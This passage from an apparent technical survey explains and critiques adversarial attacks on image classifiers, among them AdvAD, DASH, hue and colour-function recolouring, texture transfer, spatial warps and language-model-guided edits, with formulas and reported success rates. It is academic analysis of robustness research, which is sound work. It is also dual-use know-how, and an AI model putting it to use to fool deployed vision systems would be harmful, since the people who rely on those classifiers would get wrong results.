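The guidance is therefore proportional to p, apart from changes in ∇m. It has 95% of its full strength when the victim gives the true class a probability of 0.95, and 1% when that probability is 0.01. The cap in step 5 can hide the early part of this decline, because a gradient far above the cap can halve and still exceed it. Because the guidance fades gradually, AdvAD may keep pushing the image away from the true class for a while after the first error. A classifier can misclassify an image while still giving the true class a probability of 0.3, for example.

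PGD, by contrast, usually uses the loss −log p. The gradient of this loss, −(1 − p) · ∇m, tends to grow as the attack succeeds. The common l_infinity version also uses only the gradient's sign, so it keeps taking full steps after the classifier mislabels the image, until it reaches the edge of the norm ball.

### Why the total change stays within a pixel budget

Small changes to the noise over 1,000 steps could add up to a large change in the picture. The DDIM formula rules this out if the cap is right. Let s_t = √( (1 − α_t) / α_t ), the ratio of noise to image at level t. Dividing the DDIM step by √α_{t−1} gives

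x_{t−1} / √α_{t−1} = x_t / √α_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) · ε̂_t

Each step now subtracts a weighted amount of noise from a rescaled image. Adding up the steps from T down to 1 cancels all the images in between. At level 0, α is 1 and s is 0, and at level T the rescaled image is x + s_T · ε. The result is

x_adv − x = Σ (s_t − s_{t−1}) · (ε − ε̂_t), summed over t from 1 to T

The random noise cancels out, except for its effect on the differences that the attack introduced. If the attack never changes the noise, every difference is zero and the result is the original photograph.

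The weights also add up to s_T, because in (s_T − s_{T−1}) + (s_{T−1} − s_{T−2}) + … + (s_1 − s_0) every term cancels except s_T and s_0, and s_0 is 0. If no noise value ever moves further than κ from its start, no pixel value can change by more than κ · s_T. Setting the cap κ to ξ / s_T therefore keeps each pixel's total change within ξ, however many steps the attack takes. The default ξ is 8/255.

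For example, suppose a pixel value is 0.6, its noise value is 1, and one step raises α from 0.64 to 0.81. The ratio s falls from 0.75 to about 0.484, so the step's weight is about 0.266. If the attack lowers the noise value to 0.99 for this step only, the final pixel value rises by 0.266 × 0.01, or about 0.0027. The estimate x̂_0 during that step rises by 0.0075, nearly three times as much, because it is calculated as if the changed noise applied from this step to the end.

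AdvAD is therefore a norm-bounded attack. With the default budget, its images lie inside the same 8/255 ball that many defenders use for adversarial training, so PGD could in principle produce any of them. AdvAD uses no model of natural images, so nothing in it favours changes that look natural. If people fail to notice the changes, it is mainly because they are small. The name and the diffusion formula can easily give a different impression. *DASH* (2025), for example, lists AdvAD beside DiffPGD, which uses a trained diffusion model, as "perception-aligned attacks".

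### Results on undefended networks

In white-box tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, Li and colleagues report that AdvAD succeeded 99.7% of the time at an average l_2 distance of 1.06, compared with 8.17 for PGD. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, those distances correspond to changes of about 0.7 and 5.4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The largest l_2 distance possible within the 8/255 ball is 12.2, of which PGD used two-thirds and AdvAD less than a tenth.

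Against four undefended networks, AdvAD had an average success rate of 99.9%, with an l_2 distance of 1.34 and an SSIM of 0.9971. Li and colleagues report that its success rate was 17.3 percentage points higher, and its l_2 distance 0.97 lower, than those of state-of-the-art attacks designed to be imperceptible.

That second comparison is more useful because PGD, which does not try to shrink its changes once they fit the budget, is easy to beat on this measure. C&W, which does try to keep its changes small, averaged 1.51 on a ResNet-50 in tests by Luo and colleagues. The two studies used different photographs, so their results can't be ranked precisely, but they suggest that AdvAD's lead over attacks built to make small changes is much narrower than its lead over PGD. AdvAD changes each value by less than one brightness step on average, so few people would probably notice the difference in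 an ordinary photograph.

AdvAD needs no generative network, so each step takes little computation, but it runs many steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier under attack to get the gradient. A full run of 1,000 steps takes roughly 50 times as much computation as 20 steps of PGD on the same classifier.

### Fewer steps, larger changes

Cutting the number of steps saves time and also changes the character of the attack. Li and colleagues computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tried them on another network, MobileNet-V2:

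| Steps | l_2 distance | Success on MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 18.3% |
| 10 | 7.21 | 44.3% |

Both rows have the same pixel budget, but they differ in how much of it one step can use, which the telescoping weights determine. With the linear noise schedule common in diffusion models, which has 1,000 levels, the first of 1,000 steps carries about 1% of the total weight, so it can change a pixel value by at most 0.08/255. If the attack instead uses ten evenly spaced levels, the first step carries about 60% of the weight and can change every value by about 5/255 before the attack checks the victim model again.

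A change of that size to every value has an l_2 norm of about 7.5, close to the 7.21 in the table. The likely explanation is that the ten-step attack makes most of its change in one large first step, which takes the image well past the point where ResNet-50 misclassifies it. With 1,000 steps, AdvAD can start making smaller changes soon after that point. The resulting image is only just adversarial for ResNet-50, and MobileNet-V2, whose class boundaries are somewhat different, usually still labels it correctly.

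The 99.7% success rate and l_2 distance of 1.06 therefore apply only to an attacker who has the victim model's gradients. An attacker who relies on transfer can use fewer steps, but loses most of the reduction in pixel change, because the ten-step images are nearly as far from their originals as PGD's.

An independent test is consistent with these results, though its settings are not entirely clear. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) included AdvAD in a comparison with its own diffusion-based attack. AdvAD fooled ResNet-50 on 98.6% of images, close to the original result. It fooled Inception-v3 on 37.6%, the transformer ViT-B on 14.1%, and Mixer-B, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, on 31.7%. In the paper's main comparison, PGD images computed on ResNet-50 fooled the other three networks on 30.0%, 13.3% and 41.4% of images, respectively. AdvAD therefore has no clear advantage over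 PGD in transfer.

The SSIM in that test was 0.887, far below the 0.9971 that Li and colleagues report. A shorter run would lower the score, and a different way of calculating SSIM could too. AdvAD's near-perfect similarity scores depend on how the attack is run and measured, and a comparison that omits the number of steps is hard to interpret.

### AdvAD-X and the limits of 8-bit images

Li and colleagues also built AdvAD-X, an enhanced version, to test how small the changes can become under the ideal condition that the attacked model takes the attacker's floating-point numbers directly as input. Ordinary image files don't allow this because they store each colour value as one of 256 levels.

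Suppose the attack raises a pixel value from 120 to 120.3. A classifier that takes floating-point input receives 120.3, and small shifts like this across many thousands of values can be enough to change its prediction. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file rounds the value back to 120. If every change is smaller than half a level, rounding removes the attack by restoring the original photograph exactly.

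Rounding can erase a perturbation even when its total size does not seem negligible. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by just under half a level gives an l_2 distance of about 0.76, and rounding would erase all of it. AdvAD's average distance on ResNet-50 is larger, at 1.06, so at least some of the changes in a typical image must exceed half a level and survive. AdvAD-X makes changes too small to survive rounding.

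AdvAD-X is therefore of little use to somebody who uploads a picture to a website or holds a printed sign in front of a camera, because it requires access to the pixel values after the software has decoded the file and before the classifier receives them. Its value is in showing that differences too small for an ordinary image file to record can change an undefended classifier's output.

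## Combining several attacks under a perceptual loss

Most of the attacks described so far search for one kind of change, adding to or subtracting from each pixel value. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) argues that no single kind of change can reach all the images that look like the original. An attack that adds small amounts of noise is unlikely to find a slightly shifted copy of a photograph, because the copy is far from the original in pixel distance. Shifting or warping an image of a plain wall does almost nothing, but noise can still make a difference there. An attacker who combines the two has more ways to fool the classifier and may need less of each.

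### Adding a small warp to pixel noise

In a warp, each pixel takes its value from a nearby point in the original, and the attack interpolates if that point lies between pixels. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and its right-hand neighbour has the value 200. Noise with a budget of 8/255 can change the pixel by up to 8 steps. A warp of 0.4 pixels towards the neighbour changes it by 40, because the new value is 60% of the old one plus 40% of the neighbour's. In a patch of sky where neighbouring pixels differ by only 2 steps, the same warp changes a value by less than 2, while noise can still change it by 8.

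Jordan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let δ be the limit on noise and ε the limit on the warp, which may be at most one pixel. The combination reaches images that neither change can reach alone if the photograph contains

- a pixel that differs from all its neighbours by less than δ/2ε, and
- another pixel that differs from a horizontal or vertical neighbour by at least δ/ε.

With limits of 8 steps and 0.4 pixels, these thresholds are 10 and 20 steps. Ordinary photographs easily meet these conditions, and all 384 CIFAR-10 images the researchers checked had areas of both kinds. The theorem doesn't show that the extra images fool a classifier, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

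A CIFAR-10 network was trained on attacks that combined noise of up to 8/255 with warps of up to 1.6 pixels, then attacked with different limits. These later attacks used PGD to adjust the noise and the warp together, with a penalty that encouraged neighbouring pixels to move in similar directions. The similarity columns give average LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and average 1 − SSIM multiplied by 100, so lower values mean closer to the original.

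| Noise limit (of 255) | Warp limit (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Allowing a 0.4-pixel warp on top of the full noise budget should lower accuracy, since the attacker can still do everything they could before. More surprisingly, the images also moved closer to their originals. This is probably because the attack's loss stops rewarding further changes once the network makes an error, and the warp lets the attack cause an error with less noise. Even with half the noise budget, a 0.8-pixel warp did better than noise alone on all three measures. With the full 1.6-pixel warp, the attack was much stronger, but the images were further from their originals than with noise alone.

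In another test, they modified C&W to minimise LPIPS instead of the l_2 norm, put no limit on the noise or the warp, and attacked a network trained only on noise. The attack fooled the network on every image with or without the warp, but the warp reduced the average LPIPS by about a third and 1 − SSIM by slightly more. These results support combining changes, but only as measured by LPIPS and SSIM, since the study had no human viewers.

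When the changes were limited, the same noise-trained network classified 38.1% of images correctly under noise, 14.0% under warps and 5.4% under both. Small rotations and shifts alone had little effect, leaving accuracy at 58.9%, but adding them to noise cut it from 38.1% to 18.7%. Training on noise and warps together raised accuracy against noise and warps combined only to the 9.7% in the table.

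### Choosing the order of the changes

Jordan and colleagues found that the order of noise and spatial changes made little difference, but they did not include colour changes, for which order can matter. For example, if one edit adds 0.2 to a pixel value and another multiplies it by 1.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.9 when the addition comes first and 0.8 when the multiplication does.

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023) have the attacker optimise the order of the operations. Their composite semantic attack can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, and add l_infinity noise. PGD adjusts each operation within its own allowed range. The six operations have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image.

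The attack therefore begins by representing the order as a table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each operation. Every row and column adds up to 1. At each position, the attack applies all the operations and averages the results using the weights in that row. The average changes smoothly with the weights, so the attack can compute how to change them to raise the classifier's loss. It adjusts the weights, rescales the rows and columns to add up to 1 again, and then chooses the single order that best matches the table. It uses the averaged images only to find this order, and produces the final image by applying the operations one after another.

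### How DASH mixes attacks

DASH (Differentiable Attack SearcH), which *DASH* presented at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, also averages the results of several attacks, but it keeps the average as the adversarial image. Its ingredients are ten existing attacks on pixel values:

- FGSM and PGD, and BIM, which repeats the FGSM step.
- MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, which add momentum to those steps.
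- TI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM++, which were designed to transfer better between models.
- C&W, and FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image.

An eleventh option, None, returns the image unchanged. The researchers gave the l_infinity attacks a budget of 7/255. C&W has no such limit because it only trades off the size of the change against the classification loss.

DASH works in stages. Write x_0 for the original image and x_j for the image after stage j. Each base attack A_i runs separately on the image from the previous stage, and DASH takes a weighted average of the results:

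x_j = Σ_i w_{j,i} · A_i(x_{j−1})

w_{j,i} = exp(α_{j,i}) / Σ_k exp(α_{j,k})

The second line turns a set of freely adjustable numbers α into positive weights that add up to 1. DASH learns the α values by minimising a meta-loss on the image x_N from the last stage:

L = 1.3 · p_y(x_N) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x_0, x_N))

Here p_y is the probability the victim assigns to the true class. Training runs for 100 epochs and adjusts only the weights on the base attacks, which keep their usual settings. The example command in the published code uses three stages, which gives 33 weights with the full pool of attacks. DASH learns one set of weights for each victim and uses it on every image.

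This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to one pixel of an image when the pool contains PGD, C&W and None. The pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale.

1. In stage 1, PGD raises the pixel to 107, C&W raises it to 103 and None leaves it at 100. The α values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, which give weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 104.4.
2. In stage 2, all three start from the image that contains this 104.4. PGD can now go up to 111.4, C&W chooses 106.4 and None keeps 104.4. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pixel ends at 109.2.
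3. Suppose the finished image has an SSIM of 0.94 and the victim gives the true class a probability of 0.04. The meta-loss is 1.3 × 0.04 + 0.06, or 0.112. During training, DASH would now change the α values of both stages slightly to reduce it.

The meta-loss rewards confident errors. If the victim already mislabels an image but still gives the true class a probability of 0.3, lowering that to 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.26. This would offset a drop in SSIM of up to 0.26, which is large. With the settings used here, C&W's objective does not reward going further after the first error. On one CIFAR-100 network, training moved weight away from C&W for this reason, and *DASH* acknowledges that the more confident errors reduce visual similarity somewhat.

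### Reported results

The researchers attacked seven adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models: three for CIFAR-10, three for CIFAR-100 (similar thumbnails in 100 classes) and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. They used 1,000 random test images from each dataset. They measured success on the images as the attack produced them and after each of four treatments that may remove an attack, such as JPEG compression. The success rates below cover five of the networks and are averaged over these five conditions.

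| Victim | DASH success (%) | AdvAD success (%) | DASH SSIM | AdvAD SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 99.6 | 62.5 | 0.932 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 98.7 | 62.7 | 0.929 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues | 99.8 | 79.1 | 0.944 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 99.7 | 77.4 | 0.947 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues | 99.2 | 81.6 | 0.951 | 0.839 |

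On the ImageNet network, DASH averaged a 97.0% attack success rate with an SSIM of 0.965. *DASH* highlights a 20.63% improvement over AdvAD, which is a gain in percentage points, from 79.14% to 99.77% on the CIFAR-100 network of Cui and colleagues. On that network, DASH also improved SSIM by about 0.11, LPIPS by 0.015 and FID by 5.7.

### Why almost every image fooled a robust network

A robust network normally resists a good share of attacks inside its norm ball, so success rates close to 100% suggest that the images lie outside it. The results for C&W, one of DASH's own ingredients, point the same way. These are the figures for the CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues:

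| Attack | Success, untreated (%) | Success after JPEG (%) | Average of five (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 98.9 | 70.2 | 76.4 | 0.953 | 0.0208 |
| AutoAttack | 77.9 | 77.5 | 70.5 | 0.868 | 0.0276 |
| AdvAD | 67.4 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 0.826 | 0.0271 |
| DASH | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0.929 | 0.0161 |

On untreated images, C&W alone succeeded as often as DASH and had a higher SSIM, though a worse LPIPS. Against the CIFAR-100 network behind the headline claim, C&W succeeded on 100% of untreated images. An attack with no limit on its changes can nearly always find some image that the network gets wrong. DASH mainly adds resistance to treatment. C&W stops just past the point of misclassification, where compression can easily undo its effect, whereas DASH continues until the network is confidently wrong. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that DASH can break a robust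 network that other attacks can't.

Chaining stages also lets DASH exceed the budget set for its norm-bounded attacks. Within one stage, averaging images from the same norm ball gives another image in that ball. But each new stage centres the ball on the previous stage's output, so changes can add up, as in the example, where a budget of 7 produced a change of 9.2. Three stages could change a pixel value by up to 21/255 even without C&W. *DASH* describes no projection back towards the original image and reports no final pixel distance, so the actual size of the changes is unknown. On ImageNet, even a single stage can exceed the usual limit, because RobustBench evaluates l_infinity robustness there at 4/255.

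The researchers replaced the pixel budget with a perceptual one, and by that standard DASH does well. Its images are closer to the originals than AdvAD's on SSIM, LPIPS and FID, though the SSIM comparison is slightly unfair because DASH trains on SSIM. Oddly, when the researchers replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the meta-loss, the average LPIPS got worse, from 0.0139 to 0.0155. A few dozen weights shared by all images evidently give only loose control over how the result looks. No human viewers compared the images.

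It is less clear whether the comparison with AdvAD was fair. *DASH* does not report the pixel budget used for AdvAD. If it was the default of 8/255, DASH could change pixels by more. AdvAD's SSIM of about 0.83 is also far below the near-perfect scores that Li and colleagues measured on undefended networks. Part of this gap may arise because the size of AdvAD's changes depends on the network's confidence in the right label, which probably falls more slowly in robust networks. C&W is a stronger baseline in any case. On the network behind the headline claim, it averaged 84.1% over the five conditions with an SSIM of 0.944, so DASH leads it by 15.6 points with almost no difference in SSIM.

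In the DASH tests, AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues on 77.9% of images. RobustBench lists that network at about 67% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, so the attack should fool it on only about a third. Either the attack had a much larger effective budget than usual or the researchers ran the network differently, for example with other input scaling. The ranking of the attacks may still hold, but the absolute success rates can't be compared with those from standard tests.

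How success is counted doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the benchmark's figure already includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The DASH figures seem to include them too, because the test images were a random sample and an attack counts as successful whenever the altered image gets a wrong label. Including these images matters most on CIFAR-100, where robust networks misclassify a quarter or more of unaltered images, and it inflates the success rates of weaker attacks the most. If 26% of the images were misclassified to begin with, AdvAD's 79% would mean that it fooled the network on about 72% of the rest.

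The tests also do not show whether DASH needs a base attack with no cap on perturbation size. The researchers tried five pools of base attacks on the CIFAR-100 network of Cui and colleagues, with average success rates from 95.4% to 99.8%, but all five included C&W, which has no cap. The three pools that included None, which leaves the image unchanged, had the highest SSIM, probably because mixing in the unchanged image keeps each stage's output closer to its input.

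DASH brought only small gains when used with four query attacks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the mixture averaged 62.5% over the five conditions, against 60.5% for the best single attack. On a vision transformer, the figures were 71.1% and 71.0%, a difference well within the variation between samples.

Transfer results were more mixed. DASH images computed on the CIFAR-100 network of Cui and colleagues fooled three other robust networks 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% for AdvAD. When the surrogate was the network of Addepalli and colleagues, AdvAD was slightly ahead, at 63.7% to 63.1%, although *DASH* claims the top average for every surrogate.

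## Attacks that change colour, texture or shape

DASH and the attacks it mixes can change every pixel value separately. An attacker can instead pick an edit that occurs in ordinary photography, such as a colour shift or a slight bend, and search for settings that fool the classifier. Whether the result looks natural depends on the edit and on any extra rules the attack imposes.

### Shifting every hue at once

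Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each colour by its hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1, and saturation is the strength of the colour. Value is the brightness, given by the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attack adds the same number to every pixel's hue and a second number to every pixel's saturation. It leaves value unchanged to try to preserve shapes, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects.

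Take a red pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50:

- Its value is 200, its saturation is (200 − 50)/200 = 0.75, and its hue is 0.
- Moving the hue a third of the way round the wheel turns the pixel green, with values of 50, 200 and 50.
- Two of the three numbers have changed by 150, almost 19 times what an 8/255 bound allows. The l_2 distance is √(150² + 150²), or about 212, where the bound allows at most 14 for one pixel.
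- The largest number is still 200, so the value in HSV has not changed at all.

Even a sixtieth of a turn would raise the green number from 50 to 65 and exceed the bound. But HSV value is a crude measure of brightness. The usual formula for converting colours to grey gives 95 for the red pixel and 138 for the green one, so a person would see the green one as lighter.

The attack needs no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts, starting with almost no change in saturation and gradually allowing more, and stops when the classifier mislabels the image. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of an ordinary VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue shift caused an error on only about 14% of images, so most of the drop comes from repeated tries. With white-box access, an attacker can instead adjust the shifts by gradient descent, as *Efficient Search of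 Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) describes.

The colour-shift attack cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 8.4%, far below its 50.0% under white-box PGD. A VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on randomly colour-shifted images kept 69.1% accuracy, so training on such images can teach a network to withstand much of the attack.

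The method does not prevent unnatural colours, such as blue skin or purple grass.

### One function for all colours

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the attacker finer control than a single hue shift, using a function f that maps each colour to a new one. All pixels of the same colour still change together, but reds can become lighter while blues stay the same.

Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a grid of points in colour space, each with its own new colour. For a colour between grid points, it interpolates from the eight surrounding ones. The search adjusts the new colours at the grid points, and two rules restrain it. No coordinate of a colour may move by more than a fixed amount (0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale in the main tests), and a penalty discourages similar colours from moving in different directions:

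minimise L_adv(f, x) + λ · Σ ‖ (f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h) ‖_2

The sum runs over neighbouring grid points g and h. If green and yellow-green both become lighter by the same amount, that pair adds nothing to the penalty. L_adv falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting a wrong label. The attack uses PGD to solve the optimisation problem, so it needs gradients.

The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers, which is 16 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Many of these points lie far from any colour in a given picture. Still, the limit and the penalty keep the edit modest, rather than the size of the search space.

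Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv attack worked much better in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, than in RGB. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of up to 8/255, the CIELUV version left 50.6% accuracy and the RGB version left 74.9%. Converting every image to grey before classification did not help, because ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as hue. An undefended network that classified grey images fell to 4.1% accuracy.

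### Colours and textures learned from photographs

cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, leaves the choice of plausible colours to a neural network that others had trained to colour grey photographs. This network takes the lightness of the picture, a few colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. cAdv keeps the lightness and adjusts the hints and the mask, using gradients that pass through both the victim and the colouring network, until the victim returns a wrong label chosen in advance. The colouring network has learned from real photographs, so its colours tend to stop at the edges of objects.

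Some objects, such as umbrellas, can plausibly be many colours, but a road is nearly always grey. cAdv therefore groups the pixels into eight colour clusters and measures the colouring network's uncertainty about each. It takes its starting hints from the true colours of the least uncertain clusters, so the road stays close to grey while the umbrella can change colour. Taking hints from more clusters made the pictures look more realistic, but fewer of them fooled other networks.

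The researchers also tried changing the weights of the colouring network itself, which produced unrealistic colours. When the target label was "golf cart", a green tint spread over the picture, and when it was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. The attacked classifier had apparently learned to associate golf carts with grass and tench with water.

The companion attack, tAdv, borrows texture from another picture. It searches over the pixels directly, again with gradients:

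minimise α · (difference in texture from the source picture) + β · (loss for the chosen wrong label)

It measures texture by how strongly pairs of a network's features occur together, regardless of where in the picture. To keep the result plausible, it takes the texture from the picture of the wrong class whose features are closest to the original's, and it stops the search after a few steps, because a longer search can turn a photograph into something like a painting.

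Both attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on at least 98% of images. The researchers then tested the same images on an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. cAdv images made with the recommended setting fooled the ordinary version 14.1% of the time and the trained version 12.5%. tAdv images made with the strongest setting fooled them 22.3% and 6.9% of the time. Adversarial training seems to have removed most of the effect of texture but little of the effect of colour. This may be because texture consists of fine detail, like the noise used in adversarial training, while cAdv changes colour smoothly over large areas. But all the rates are low, and the researchers did not attack the trained network directly, so the results are only weak evidence of how well it would resist a white-box attack.

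### Using the content of the scene

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, protect the parts of a picture where people would notice odd colours. A segmentation network, which labels each region of a scene, first finds people, vegetation, sky and water. ColorFool then works in Lab, a colour space with one number for lightness and two for colour: a runs from green to red, and b from blue to yellow. It never changes the lightness. For each region it draws one random shift of a and one of b, under these rules:

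- People keep their colours.
- Vegetation may move only within the green and yellow range.
- Sky and water may move only within the green and blue range.
- Everything else, such as walls and curtains, may take any colour.

The shifts start small and grow with each failed try. ColorFool uses no gradients from the victim, only its answers.

One ResNet-110 was trained on CIFAR-10 using both adversarial examples and a loss that pushes the features of different classes apart. ColorFool changed the network's prediction on 99.9% of images, the hue and saturation shift on 96.6%, and BIM, which had generated the adversarial training examples, on 50.0%. These rates include changed predictions on images that the network had already misclassified.

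The evidence that ColorFool's images look natural is weaker. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues scored the images with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph. On ImageNet, the images scored between 5.23 and 5.24, about the same as unaltered photographs. But a version of ColorFool without protected regions, whose colours the researchers call unrealistic, scored between 5.23 and 5.25, so NIMA evidently does not detect the problem that the protected regions are meant to prevent.

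Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that the choice of protected regions rests on the researchers' intuition. Their attack, NCF, takes its colours from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. For each of 150 kinds of object, such as cars or mountains, a library holds 20 sets of colours that really occur. NCF segments the photograph, draws a set at random for each kind of object in it, and blends the sets in proportion to the area that each object covers. It then moves the colours of the picture towards this target:

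x′ = T (x − μ_x) + μ_H

Here x is the colour of a pixel in Lab, and μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the picture and the target. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that gives the picture the same spread of colours as the target. NCF tries 50 random targets on a surrogate model, keeps the one that comes closest to fooling it, and adjusts T slightly using the surrogate's gradients. It repeats this ten times and submits the best result to the victim model.

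NCF applies the same T to the whole picture, so a green car and the grass beside it change together. In this respect, NCF is closer to ReColorAdv than to ColorFool, but it uses colours from real scenes instead of tightly limiting how much each colour can change.

NCF needs gradients from the surrogate but no access to the victim. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it fooled an ordinary VGG-19 on 72.1% of photographs, compared with 46.9% for the hue and saturation shift and 27.8% for ColorFool. These rates appear to include the 11.4% of photographs that VGG-19 misclassified even without alteration. Yuan and colleagues report that, on defended models, NCF beat earlier colour attacks by an average of 10.0 to 25.3 percentage points. That average mixes adversarially trained networks with filters such as JPEG compression, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

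### Moving pixels

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduce stAdv, an attack that warps the image instead of changing its colours directly. Jordan and colleagues combined this kind of warp with noise. stAdv searches over a flow field, which gives each pixel i a horizontal offset Δu_i and a vertical offset Δv_i to the point in the original image where it gets its new colour. If that point falls between pixels, stAdv averages the four pixels around it, giving nearer ones more weight. For a point 0.4 pixels across and 0.5 down from the top-left pixel of the four, the weights in each row are 0.3 for the left pixel and 0.2 for the right.

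The average changes smoothly with the flow, so the attacker can use the victim's gradients to solve

minimise L_adv + τ · Σ √[ (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ]

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pixels p and q. If two neighbours both move half a pixel to the right, they add nothing to the penalty. If one moves and the other stays, they add 0.5. The penalty thus keeps lines from wobbling or tearing, but it sets no limit on how far things move, and shifting the whole picture costs nothing.

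stAdv fooled two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on about 99% of images. In the user study of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, warped photographs scored 0.470 against an ideal of 0.5, about level with the recommended setting of cAdv.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested recolouring, noise and warping on CIFAR-10 networks with different training. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

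| Training | Unaltered | Recolouring | Noise, 8/255 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Warping | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 |

Both networks trained against noise did better against recolouring than against noise, so a natural kind of edit is not always a stronger attack. The hue shift that cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 8.4% could turn red into green, whereas ReColorAdv can change each colour only slightly, and some of these changes probably resemble the training noise. Warping did more damage, probably because it moves edges, where small shifts change pixel values a lot. Still, TRADES, which trains only on noise, protected against warping as well as training on warps did.

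### Searching through everyday edits

All these attacks fix the type of edit in advance. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written instructions instead, such as a request to add fog or to place the object in a different setting. Their attack, ASA, works in rounds:

1. A language model that can also read images looks at the photograph and proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather, and one to the material or colour of the object.
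2. An image generator, FLUX.2, carries out each instruction.
3. The victim scores the three pictures. ASA ranks them by margin, the lead of the best wrong label over the right one.
4. ASA joins the best instruction to the others with "and", and keeps a combination only if it improves the score.
5. In the next round, the language model proposes variations on the edit that did best and avoids what the others had in common.

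When the victim model gets an edited picture wrong, the language model compares that picture with the original. ASA accepts the picture only if the main object is still the same and the edit looks plausible. The search uses at most 100 queries and needs no gradients.

ASA fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of images and seven other networks on 77.9% to 97.7%. Successful attacks took about 6 to 14 queries on average. The rates probably leave out images that a network already misclassified, because most of the rates don't correspond to a whole number of images out of the full set of 1,000.

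ASA fooled the two adversarially trained networks, an Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, most often, with success rates of 97.7% and 95.9%. Both were trained with an early method that used single-step attacks and are much weaker defences than networks trained with PGD, so these results are little guide to how ASA would do against current robust models. Song, Go and Jung also tested colour attacks on these two networks, using images computed on Swin, a vision transformer. NCF fooled them on 30.7% and 28.0% of images and ColorFool on 37.8% and 29.5%, while ASA's images, found by querying Swin, fooled them at rates of 62.3% and 54.6%.

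Some instructions work on more than one picture. The researchers took instructions that had fooled Swin and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Eleven networks misclassified an average of 43.4% of the edited photographs. Instructions from a version without the guided search reached 31.1%. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on the guided search. Both figures include photographs that the networks would have misclassified anyway. Part of the gap may also come from classes where the simpler version found no instruction, since these count as failures.

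ASA changes pictures more than the colour attacks do. Its pictures scored about 0.78 on a similarity measure based on the features of DINOv2, an image network, compared with 0.95 or more for NCF and ColorFool. The same model proposes and evaluates the edits, and no people checked whether the finished pictures looked natural or still showed the original class.

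## Adversarial images generated from scratch

ASA and the other attacks described so far start from a picture whose label is known. An attacker can instead start from a label, such as "stop sign", and use a generative model to produce a picture that the victim classifier mislabels. People then have to check what the picture shows.

### Searching the latent of a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent z, which is a list of random numbers, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Song and colleagues used a variant called AC-GAN. Its generator g(z, y) also takes a class label y, and an auxiliary classifier c learns to label both real and generated images. Training rewards the generator when c labels its image as y, so the generator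 learns to produce images of that class.

The attack leaves the trained networks unchanged and searches for a suitable z:

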